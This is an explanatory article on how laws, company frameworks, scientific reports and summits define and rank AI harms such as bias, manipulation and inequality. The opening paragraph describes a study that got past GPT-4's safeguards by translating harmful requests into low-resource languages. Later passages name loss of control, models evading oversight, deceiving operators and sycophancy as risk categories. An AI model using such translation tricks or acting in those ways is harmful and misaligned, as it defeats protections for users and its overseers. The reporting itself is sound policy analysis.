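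Safeguards are also weaker in these languages. Models give unsafe answers more readily than in English, according to the UN Panel, and filters may not recognise local forms of abuse, such as a scam in an East African language that targets mobile money accounts. In a 2023 experiment, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. At least one of the translations got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests, while the English originals succeeded less than 1% of the time. Newer models do better, but anybody with a translation program can exploit the weakness, so poor language coverage can also weaken protection against the severe misuse that frontier AI policy is mainly about.

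### What could narrow the gaps

Falling prices are the best reason for optimism. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and prices have kept falling. Small firms and poor countries can soon afford what only rich ones could buy two years earlier. The leaders will have better models by then, which matters a great deal to firms competing to write the best software but very little to a clinic that needs reliable translation. Adopters will still have to pay for other things, such as training staff and organising data.

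Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Sensitive data can stay in the country, local developers can adapt the model to their own language, and the producer can't withdraw it. The UN Panel describes a health assistant in one country's national app that was right in 93% of first-line assessments, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. But open models still need chips, and the largest need many. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards without its producer noticing. Restricting open models to prevent catastrophes, however, would take away one of the main tools for closing the AI divide.

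Less skilled workers do gain from AI, but those gains may not raise their income. Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026), in *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가*, found that AI cut South Koreans' working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half a week, with the largest savings among the less skilled and the heaviest users. But the correlation between time saved and extra output was zero, as Kim reports in *Bank of Korea report*. Workers may have had an easier week, which benefits them but gives employers no reason to pay them more.

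Help with a task can also get in the way of learning it. In a Turkish experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils, also cited by the Panel, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without one, but worse once they had to work without it. A tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. A junior employee who relies on AI could similarly look as good as a senior colleague only while the tool is available.

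Changing jobs may help workers more than waiting for a rise. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to move into a new occupation, often IT support or office work that requires no formal qualification. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. People often change occupation for better pay, so the difference can't all be attributed to AI, and too few people moved to raise average earnings. In Makridis and Johnston's American data, employment rose with AI exposure in states where people already changed jobs often, but the effect was close to zero in other states.

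## Which harms count as systemic risks under rules and company frameworks

The developer of an AI model has special duties to prevent a serious harm only if a law or the company's own policy defines that harm as one it must address, whether it is a manipulated election, a biased hiring tool or falling wages. The most detailed definition is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines the term more narrowly than the *International AI Safety Report*, which applies it to broad social effects of AI such as labour disruption.

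### The definition, clause by clause

The Act first defines which models its systemic-risk rules cover. Under Article 51, they cover models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent.

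The developer of such a model must then look for systemic risks in the EU sense, which Article 3(65) defines by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the businesses that build products on it to their customers.

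Two examples show how much depends on the wording. In one, several hundred employers screen CVs with products built on the same leading language model, which marks down older applicants. In the other, an agency uses that model to run two hundred false accounts that argue with voters for weeks before an election. (A small model that one firm trained on its own past hires is not general-purpose, so the definition does not apply to it at all.)

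| Condition | Biased CV screening | Automated influence campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Doubtful, since weaker models are biased too | Likely if the campaign needs an advanced model, doubtful if a small one would do |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Yes, through wide use or harm to the right to equal treatment | Yes, if it is large enough to harm society as a whole |
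| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Yes, because the bias passes from one model into many products | Unclear, because the agency uses the model directly and the falsehoods spread through social media |

The CV screener fits the last condition better than the influence campaign does. The only obstacle to counting it is the word "specific". On a strict reading, a risk is specific to advanced capabilities only if weaker models do not pose it. Older models such as GPT-3.5-turbo were already biased in hiring tests, so bias would not qualify. On a looser reading, the risk need only be tied to the kind of model that has such capabilities, so discrimination by a very widely used model would count.

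The strict reading also makes it somewhat harder to count influence campaigns as a systemic risk, because persuasion training made a small downloadable model as persuasive as GPT-4o. The case for treating manipulation as a frontier risk is stronger for capabilities such as running many consistent accounts for weeks, or 2026 models' ability to out-argue champion debaters.

Job losses would meet the first condition more easily than bias, since a more capable model can take over more work. Inequality between countries is the least likely to qualify, because the impact has to fall on the EU market. For example, if a chatbot replaces a call centre in Manila, the harm to the Philippines does not count.

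The Act's recitals, an introduction that guides interpretation but creates no duties, tend to support the looser reading. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks that international bodies have identified, including weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models, but also "harmful bias and discrimination" and "the facilitation of disinformation". It also states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. *Recital 111*, as reproduced by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports both readings. It opens by stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but then allows a model to qualify through its reach alone.

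### How discrimination left the compulsory list

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details of these duties. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show this in some other way. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code, with comments from about a thousand participants. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on societal risks.

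The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) called the list "overly focused on potentially severe risks" of unclear likelihood and wanted better-evidenced risks to fundamental rights to come first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, worried in its comment *EU AI Act* that work on risks with more recent evidence would "go under-resourced".

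The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, listed five compulsory risks, which still included "large-scale, illegal discrimination". This risk covered the use of models in important automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns to many later products, but not deliberate misuse. The drafters said that they had looked for risks that major international frameworks recognised and that developers could assess. They acknowledged that a developer might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. Discrimination in hiring is an example, because a developer can run name-swapping tests but cannot choose an employer's cut-off score.

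In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the compulsory systemic risks to four. It moved discrimination from the compulsory list to a list of other risks "for potential consideration", alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and false content.

The drafters' first reason was that they had narrowed the compulsory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Their second was that some of the risks they had removed, though serious, were "better addressed" by the Act's rules on AI systems and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. The second reason assumes a division of labour in which a developer supplies a model with many uses, while an employer and its software supplier, for example, decide whether the model ranks job applicants and what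 happens to those with low scores.

The second reason alone would also have excluded manipulation, because the Act separately bans certain manipulative AI systems and EU law on online platforms requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections. The drafters even used the Commission's guidelines on banned practices to explain what they meant by harmful manipulation. So the test of high-impact capabilities has to justify treating the two harms differently. Because small models can also be persuasive, that test distinguishes the harms less clearly than the drafters suggest.

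The description of manipulation also changed between drafts. The December 2024 draft mentioned large-scale election interference and distorted public discourse. The March 2025 draft focused on causing people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, with significant harm on a large scale, and did not mention elections. The final version restored a reference to democratic processes.

### What the final Code requires

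The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its full text is online in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a website by one of the vice-chairs. Signatories always have to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed either at the public on a large scale or at those who take especially important decisions

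Harmful manipulation requires strategic distortion, so it does not cover all false content. The influence campaign with two hundred accounts fits the category well, but a chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling day does not.

Under the Code, each signatory follows a set procedure to decide whether a risk to fundamental rights is systemic (EU sense). It must first list the risks from its model that could be systemic, drawing on five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. The examples it must use include non-discrimination, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and false content. It then checks each listed risk against the three conditions of Article 3(65). If discrimination meets them, the signatory must analyse it, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and hold back or change the model if it is not. If the signatory concludes that discrimination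 is not specific to high-impact capabilities, the assessment of that risk ends.

The final text of the Code requires signatories to consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk, but they can still decide that it is not, and can cite the drafters' own reading of the Act in support. Critics often call discrimination "optional" under the Code, which describes the third draft better than the final text. Only four risks are compulsory whatever the signatory concludes, so Torchio and Goodger were too generous when they welcomed the final text for, in their view, no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. They themselves want discrimination added at the next revision.

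The Code also treats the four compulsory risks more strictly at the next stage, where signatories must define measurable levels of each risk based on what the model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. This makes sense for weapons, where a developer can assess whether a model could guide a novice through a given step, but it suits bias poorly because bias is a tendency rather than an ability.

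However, the Code lets signatories use criteria other than capability levels for risks outside the four. For example, a developer could refuse to release a model that fails the four-fifths rule in a standard hiring test. The difficulty of defining capability levels for discrimination is therefore not a sufficient reason to leave it out.

Whether or not the list covers the harm, a signatory whose model leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights must report the breach within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The duty may seldom lead to reports about hiring, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that a model ranked her or who developed it, and the developer cannot see the employer's decisions.

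### The dispute over "specific"

The Act's lead negotiators, most of them current or former members of the European Parliament, objected to the third draft in a public letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, cited in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). They argued that systemic risks can result from a model's large-scale adoption, not only from its most advanced capabilities. Civil society groups made a similar complaint in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) and also objected to the lower status of child sexual abuse material and intimate images.

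CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes the most detailed legal argument. The EU AI Act already limits its systemic-risk duties to a small group of powerful models. CDT objects that the Code's drafters also require each risk to come from what makes those models advanced. Most threats to fundamental rights would fail that test, although the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and counts breaches of them as serious incidents.

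This argument is stronger because the Commission can designate a model for its impact. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that, according to its makers, took too little computation to meet the Act's threshold. The Commission could still designate it, for instance because it has many users. But if only risks from frontier capabilities count, the developer of a model designated for its popularity might have to assess hardly any risks, and the designation would achieve little.

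CDT also disputes the claim that bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The hiring tests mostly do not show such a trend for race. However, more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes as one another, so the risk of the same applicants being unfairly rejected everywhere may grow with capability.

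The drafters have a good textual argument in response. If every serious harm from a widely used model counted, the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" would be redundant. In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs called this condition "the core component" of the definition. They had written the Code for about 5 to 15 companies and feared that the computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. Companies must also run costly tests for each compulsory risk. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues regard the change as a concession to corporate interests. They report that a participant in a workshop on the draft defended lighter duties as a way to keep Europe from missing out on AI innovation.

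The European Commission has not always followed the strict reading. In an explanation of the Act for the public, it gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of a systemic risk (EU sense), and accepted that less advanced models might pose such risks through their reach. The drafters' interpretation fits the first words of Article 3(65) better, while the critics' makes better sense of Recital 110 and of designation by impact. More experiments on bias would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the law means. The EU's Court of Justice could settle it, or lawmakers could amend the definition.

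### Whether the high-risk rules fill the gap

On paper, the Act supports the drafters' claim that other rules cover discrimination. It treats AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, so their suppliers must manage risks to fundamental rights, examine their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

When the drafters relied on these rules in March 2025, the rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay that November. Euronews (2025) listed the affected uses as including the evaluation of CVs, school exams and loan applications. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS states in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the rules for recruitment and other listed uses will now apply from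 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028.

In December 2026, therefore, the supplier of a CV screener does not yet have these duties, whereas developers of new models have had to assess systemic risks (EU sense) since August 2025. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers delayed the requirements by 16 months so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines first. But the delay undermines the drafters' reply for the time being, and a CV screener already on the market by the new date will generally be exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly.

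Two other parts of the Omnibus improve protection. It gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which helps because a supplier can hardly check whether its product disadvantages an ethnic minority without some data on ethnicity. From 2 December 2026, it also directly bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, harms that had moved to the optional list together with discrimination.

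Job applicants have some protection in the meantime. EU equality law prohibits discrimination in hiring whatever tool an employer uses, and data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. Both help mainly after applicants have been harmed, and only if they have some reason to suspect it.

Some gaps will remain after December 2027. A supplier must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its system or through technical information. It can test the finished product with swapped names, adjust the scoring or switch to another model, so CDT probably goes too far in concluding that bias from the underlying model will escape this duty. But a supplier cannot retrain the model, and the third draft did not require the developer to tell suppliers by default what it had done to detect bias. The Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental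 rights applies to public bodies and only some private ones, so a supermarket chain that ranks applicants would usually not have to do one.

### What the companies' own frameworks cover

Several AI companies had their own lists of severe risks before the Code existed. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on dangerous capabilities, which sets a threshold for each one and describes the protections the company will add when a model reaches it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat persuasion differently, and none of the framework versions described here has a threshold for discrimination.

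In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion in 2024. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse, such as the one that stopped an Iranian operation that used invented journalists.

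The revised framework has five criteria for a tracked risk. It must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do before, and its harm must be either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The experiments with tens of thousands of participants show that persuasion is measurable, but it meets the other criteria poorly. Propaganda is old, its effects usually build up slowly, and opinions that shifted in the experiments largely drifted back. Discrimination fails for similar reasons. A series of unfair rejections can cost someone years of earnings, but the harm builds up over time and does not kill large numbers of people.

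Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with additional harm "at severe scale". This could cover an influence campaign before an election if the model itself adds enough to the harm, but it would not cover a flood of crude fakes that any older model could have produced.

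Anthropic said in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it took the risks of highly persuasive models seriously but did not understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. The February 2026 rewrite also had no persuasion threshold and dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models and the automation of research. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has separate usage rules that prohibit customers from running influence operations.

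These choices matter less in Europe because all three companies signed the Code. By signing, OpenAI agreed to define risk levels for harmful manipulation, a few months after it had dropped persuasion from its own framework. The Code does not require the same for bias. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results of bias tests with new models, but unlike a bad result on biological weapons, a bad result on bias does not trigger the protections in their frameworks.

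### California's casualty and damage thresholds

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, defines its central term with numbers. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of three things:

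- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

California's thresholds are much lower than OpenAI's thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars, but their size is not the main obstacle to covering diffuse harms. Suppose a biased model unfairly costs 400,000 applicants an average of $5,000 each in lost wages. The total is $2 billion, twice California's threshold for damage. The harm would still not count, whatever the threshold, because wages that someone never earned are hardly lost property, the loss comes from hundreds of thousands of separate decisions, and ranking job applicants is not on the list of three.

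An influence campaign faces the same obstacles under SB 53 unless it leads to violence or theft. A campaign that only changes votes would not qualify, because it destroys no property. If a fake video set off a riot in which 60 people died, the number of deaths would be high enough, but making a video at an operator's request is not one of the three kinds of conduct. Fraud is different because SB 53 counts theft by false pretences. An AI agent that cheated investors out of more than $1 billion in one incident, without meaningful human oversight, could meet the definition.

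A narrow definition does less damage if other laws deal with the harms it excludes. California's civil rights regulations on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025, more than two years before the EU's high-risk rules are due to cover hiring. But in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the state's laws against election deepfakes, one for violating freedom of speech and the other because federal law shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

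## How summits and scientific panels divide the risks

Laws such as California's determine which harms companies must manage. Governments also decide which harms their scientific advisers study and which ones ministers discuss, and they usually decide this before anyone has compared the evidence. They do this through mandates, written instructions that set out an institution's purpose.

Suppose a government asks a panel of experts to review the risks that only the newest AI models pose. The members read hundreds of papers on cyberattacks but hardly any on bias in hiring, which falls outside their mandate because older models are biased too. Their report has no chapter on bias. A minister who reads it may conclude that bias is a minor problem, although the panel did not assess it, and give next year's budget to the topics that had chapters. Narrow mandates are useful because a panel that had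 to cover everything would cover most of it badly. But they work only if another institution covers what they leave out.

### Three editions of the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to review the science. Britain supplies the secretariat and agreed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) to continue until the review has a long-term home. Experts nominated by about 30 countries comment on the drafts, but the writers decide the content.

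The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) had 13 sections on particular risks, as did the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Bengio and colleagues cut the number to eight in February 2026.

| Topic | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on opinion | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
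| Bias | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
| Work | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Gap between countries | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
| Market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | One section each | One section each | No sections |
| Loss of control | Own section | Own section | Own section |
| Human autonomy | No section | No section | Own section |

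Earlier editions covered bias at length. In 2025 it took up about eight pages, compared with five for the manipulation of public opinion and ten for loss of control. That edition classed bias as a malfunction that can amplify racial, cultural and gender prejudices, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*. A year later, influence and manipulation had grown to seven pages and bias had none.

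Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the narrower scope. They wanted to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is weakest. The Bletchley Declaration had already separated frontier risks from broader concerns such as fairness and privacy. They also wanted to complement other reviews that cover those concerns, such as the United Nations Panel's.

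Thin evidence explains only part of the selection. Bengio and colleagues kept harms from AI-generated media, even though they write that these now have "robust empirical evidence", but research on bias still has large gaps. Hiring tests give conflicting results on which groups the newest models favour, and the risk that every employer rejects the same people could grow as models improve. A section on that possibility alone would have met the definition of an emerging risk.

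The 2026 edition also dropped the sections on market concentration and the gap between countries, which are not among the examples in the footnote explaining the cut (bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright). In his note as chair of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), Bengio had asked for the next edition to say more about the AI divide. That edition gave the subject about four pages, under a heading limited to research and development. It also stated that automation was "likely to exacerbate inequality" by moving income from workers to owners of capital, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly. The 2026 summary of labour effects covers jobs, wages and young workers, but not the split between labour and capital.

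Bengio and colleagues touch on inequality between countries only briefly, noting that AI adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for the global South, AI safety "is closely tied to inclusion". The foreword does not review evidence, and an official looking for findings on inequality between countries would need another source.

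### The UN Panel's wider mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in every area except the military. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the members are American.

The United Nations Panel interprets the exclusion of military uses as also covering malicious uses of chemical and biological technology, so far as they concern the military. The Panel therefore has less room to examine one of the standard catastrophic risks. The International AI Safety Report covers that risk but leaves out bias. Bengio works under both sets of limits, as chair of one body and co-chair of the other.

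The panel's members took up their posts the same month the narrowed Safety Report came out, so Bengio and colleagues had left the broader harms to a panel that had not yet written anything. Its first report came out in July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told the United Nations launch briefing that the members wrote it in about a month and a half.

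The Panel sorts its findings into seven domains, which the web page of the *Preliminary Report* lists in this order:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in research, medicine, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security, technical systems and the environment
- human rights, democracy and the information people rely on
- culture, personal well-being and autonomy, and the safety of children
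- how to manage and govern AI and make it reliable

The Panel places loss of control mainly under security, disinformation under human rights, and inequality under several headings. It does not rank these domains. In an earlier chapter on the evidence, it gives separate sections to the AI divide, agents that may escape control, and the erosion of a shared reality. The Panel calls concentrated power, epistemic erosion and a fragmented reality "foundational threats to democratic society".

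Disinformation is most prominent in the executive summary, where the Panel warns that risk management is falling so far behind capabilities that the gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel lists disinformation with fraud, cyberattacks and biotechnology as examples of malicious use, but does not explain how disinformation would produce a catastrophe. Near the end, under evidence gaps, it concedes that the route from individual conversations with AI to effects such as epistemic erosion "remains poorly understood". Putting disinformation beside loss of control is therefore a judgement about what is at stake, since nobody has measured the two harms and found them similar in size.

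The Panel names bias first among the main alignment risks, ahead of deception by AI systems, sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear) and loss of control, but gives it little space. It says only in a sentence or two that biased AI can lead to illegal discrimination, which often affects people who are already marginalised. The British government also linked bias to alignment in 2023, but drew no consequences from the link. The Panel's open-ended list of planned briefs includes the environment, child safety and governance instruments, but not discrimination. Neither body has so far followed up the eight pages of evidence on bias in the 2025 Safety Report.

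The Panel's authority rests on agreement among scientists from very different countries. Ressa told reporters that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on", and that the most contested ones had needed the most evidence. The report's disclaimer describes only a broad consensus and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The disclaimer fits the contents better, since some claims, such as the one about deepfakes heavily influencing elections, go further than the cases behind them support.

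Who sits on a panel also affects what it emphasises. Ressa described watching lies on social media destroy reputations in the Philippines, and argued that trust and democracy are impossible without facts. Bengio spoke mostly about systems that deceive their operators and about the concentration of power. The summary included both speakers' concerns, but a panel made up only of computer scientists might well have given Ressa's less space.

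### What governments said in Geneva

The Panel reports facts and makes no recommendations because, as Bengio put it, they would make its work "very politicized". Political questions go to a second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

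Inequality was part of the Dialogue's purpose from the beginning. The General Assembly wanted it to help close digital divides "between and within countries", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists four themes: bridging AI divides, AI's social and economic implications, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. No theme was devoted to disinformation, though it could come up under any of them.

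Six months of consultation beforehand produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable because most of them buy AI from abroad, and a ministry that cannot check a diagnostic model has an immediate problem it can describe precisely. But since their priorities differed from those of most other groups, a vote among states may be a poor measure of what people in those states fear most.

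António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted to make AI "safer, fairer, more accessible and more ethical", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, said 99% of deepfake content was sexual and 96% of it targeted women and girls. The Panel had given 99% as the share of deepfake videos targeting women and girls, so the two UN bodies circulated different versions of the statistic within a week.

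Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs, warned that people could use AI to spread propaganda and undermine democratic structures, in remarks published in UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. A side event dealt with countering disinformation, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1*.

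The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who stressed adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Two weeks earlier, US officials had rejected a global governance framework and urged countries to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The European Union called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

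The governments did not negotiate a joint text in Geneva. The two co-chairs wrote an 18-page summary, which they released on 8 September. In the short version, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they observe four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access
- divides in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit
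- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

One of the four areas is devoted to inequality between countries, but none mentions disinformation. This is probably because almost every state can support more computing power for poor countries and fewer abusive images of children, while states disagree deeply about who may call a statement false. Some participating governments jail journalists for what they label fake news, and others regard any official list of falsehoods as censorship. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the central tension of such a forum, because including everyone gives it legitimacy but pulls its decisions towards the least that all members will accept.

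The forum may also be short-lived. Its second meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that it has no mandate to meet after that, whereas the Panel's mandate runs for three years.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Each host of the summit series that began at Bletchley Park rewrote the agenda, and the key word in the event's title changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact".

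| Summit | False content | Inequality | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Bridging divides between and within countries | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signatories to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" | Reducing digital divides is a leading priority | United States and United Kingdom |
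| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not one of the seven themes | Wider access to AI is a main theme | No leading AI power |

At the Seoul summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain, ten countries and the European Union agreed on a leaders' declaration that gave safety, innovation and inclusivity equal prominence. The ministers' statement, supported by 27 countries and the EU, was more specific about danger. It described severe risks as those from models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons or that could evade human oversight. The ministers used "manipulation" to mean a model manipulating the people who supervise it, and did not count manipulation of voters by a model among the severe risks.

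Sixteen companies signed separate commitments in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, which led to many of the frontier safety frameworks now in use. They also promised to prioritize research on societal risks. Only the promise to set thresholds came with a deadline and a detailed method, and companies have put far more effort into it.

The Paris summit reversed the order of priorities. France and India, the co-chairs, obtained about 60 signatures, including China's, for a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement put access for poorer countries first, called for AI that improves working life, and urged governments to avoid market concentration. It dealt with safety mainly by commending the two earlier summits.

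The two countries that declined to sign had almost opposite objections. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security, so for Britain it contained too little about severe risk. The United States published no detailed reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that American AI would not be "co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship", a view that makes a promise to protect information integrity suspect.

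The United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, along with Britain, China and more than 80 other signatories. The declaration's main initiatives are voluntary, and its seven themes include human capital, wider access to AI resources, energy efficiency and trustworthy AI. Michael Kratsios, an American official, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

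The companies' promises in New Delhi were more concrete. Several leading developers agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, and to strengthen testing in languages that models handle badly. These measures would help fill two gaps in the evidence on inequality. As with the promises made in Seoul, a company that does nothing faces no penalty.

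Successive summits thus gave more attention to inequality between countries and less to disinformation. Bias received little attention throughout because it has no natural sponsor among heads of government. A poorer country can demand computing power from a richer one, but the applicants whom a model ranks last are scattered across all countries.

### A treaty that covers both

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is the first international treaty on AI meant to bind the countries that join. Article 5 requires them to take measures to protect democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely. Article 10 covers equality and discrimination and requires measures aimed at overcoming inequalities.

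The convention applies to AI systems in general, with no test of severity or novelty, so in this respect it covers more than any of the frontier texts. It would cover a biased hiring program that one public authority built for itself and an influence campaign run with a small downloaded model.

The convention's obligations are loose. Governments must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, they only have to address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and they can choose their own measures. National security is largely exempt. The signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, which signed under President Biden. Signatories are not bound until they ratify the treaty, which needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. At the start of 2026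 it was still short of that.

### New instructions in London and Washington

National institutes do much of the testing of frontier models, so changing their instructions can matter more than a paragraph in a summit declaration. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and included societal impacts in its work. On 14 February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A new team would study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

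After the renaming, persuasion evidently still counted as a security matter, but bias did not. A study of AI persuasion in 76,977 British adults, co-written by several of the institute's staff, appeared five months later and is among the best evidence on the subject. Britain's data protection and equality regulators still deal with bias, but they lack the institute's routine access to models before release, when developers can most easily correct them.

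American policy changed more sharply. In 2023 NIST, the federal standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A year later, in a supplement on generative AI, it listed 12 risks and put "information integrity" and "harmful bias and homogenization" on the same level as help with biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in *America's AI Action Plan*, to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

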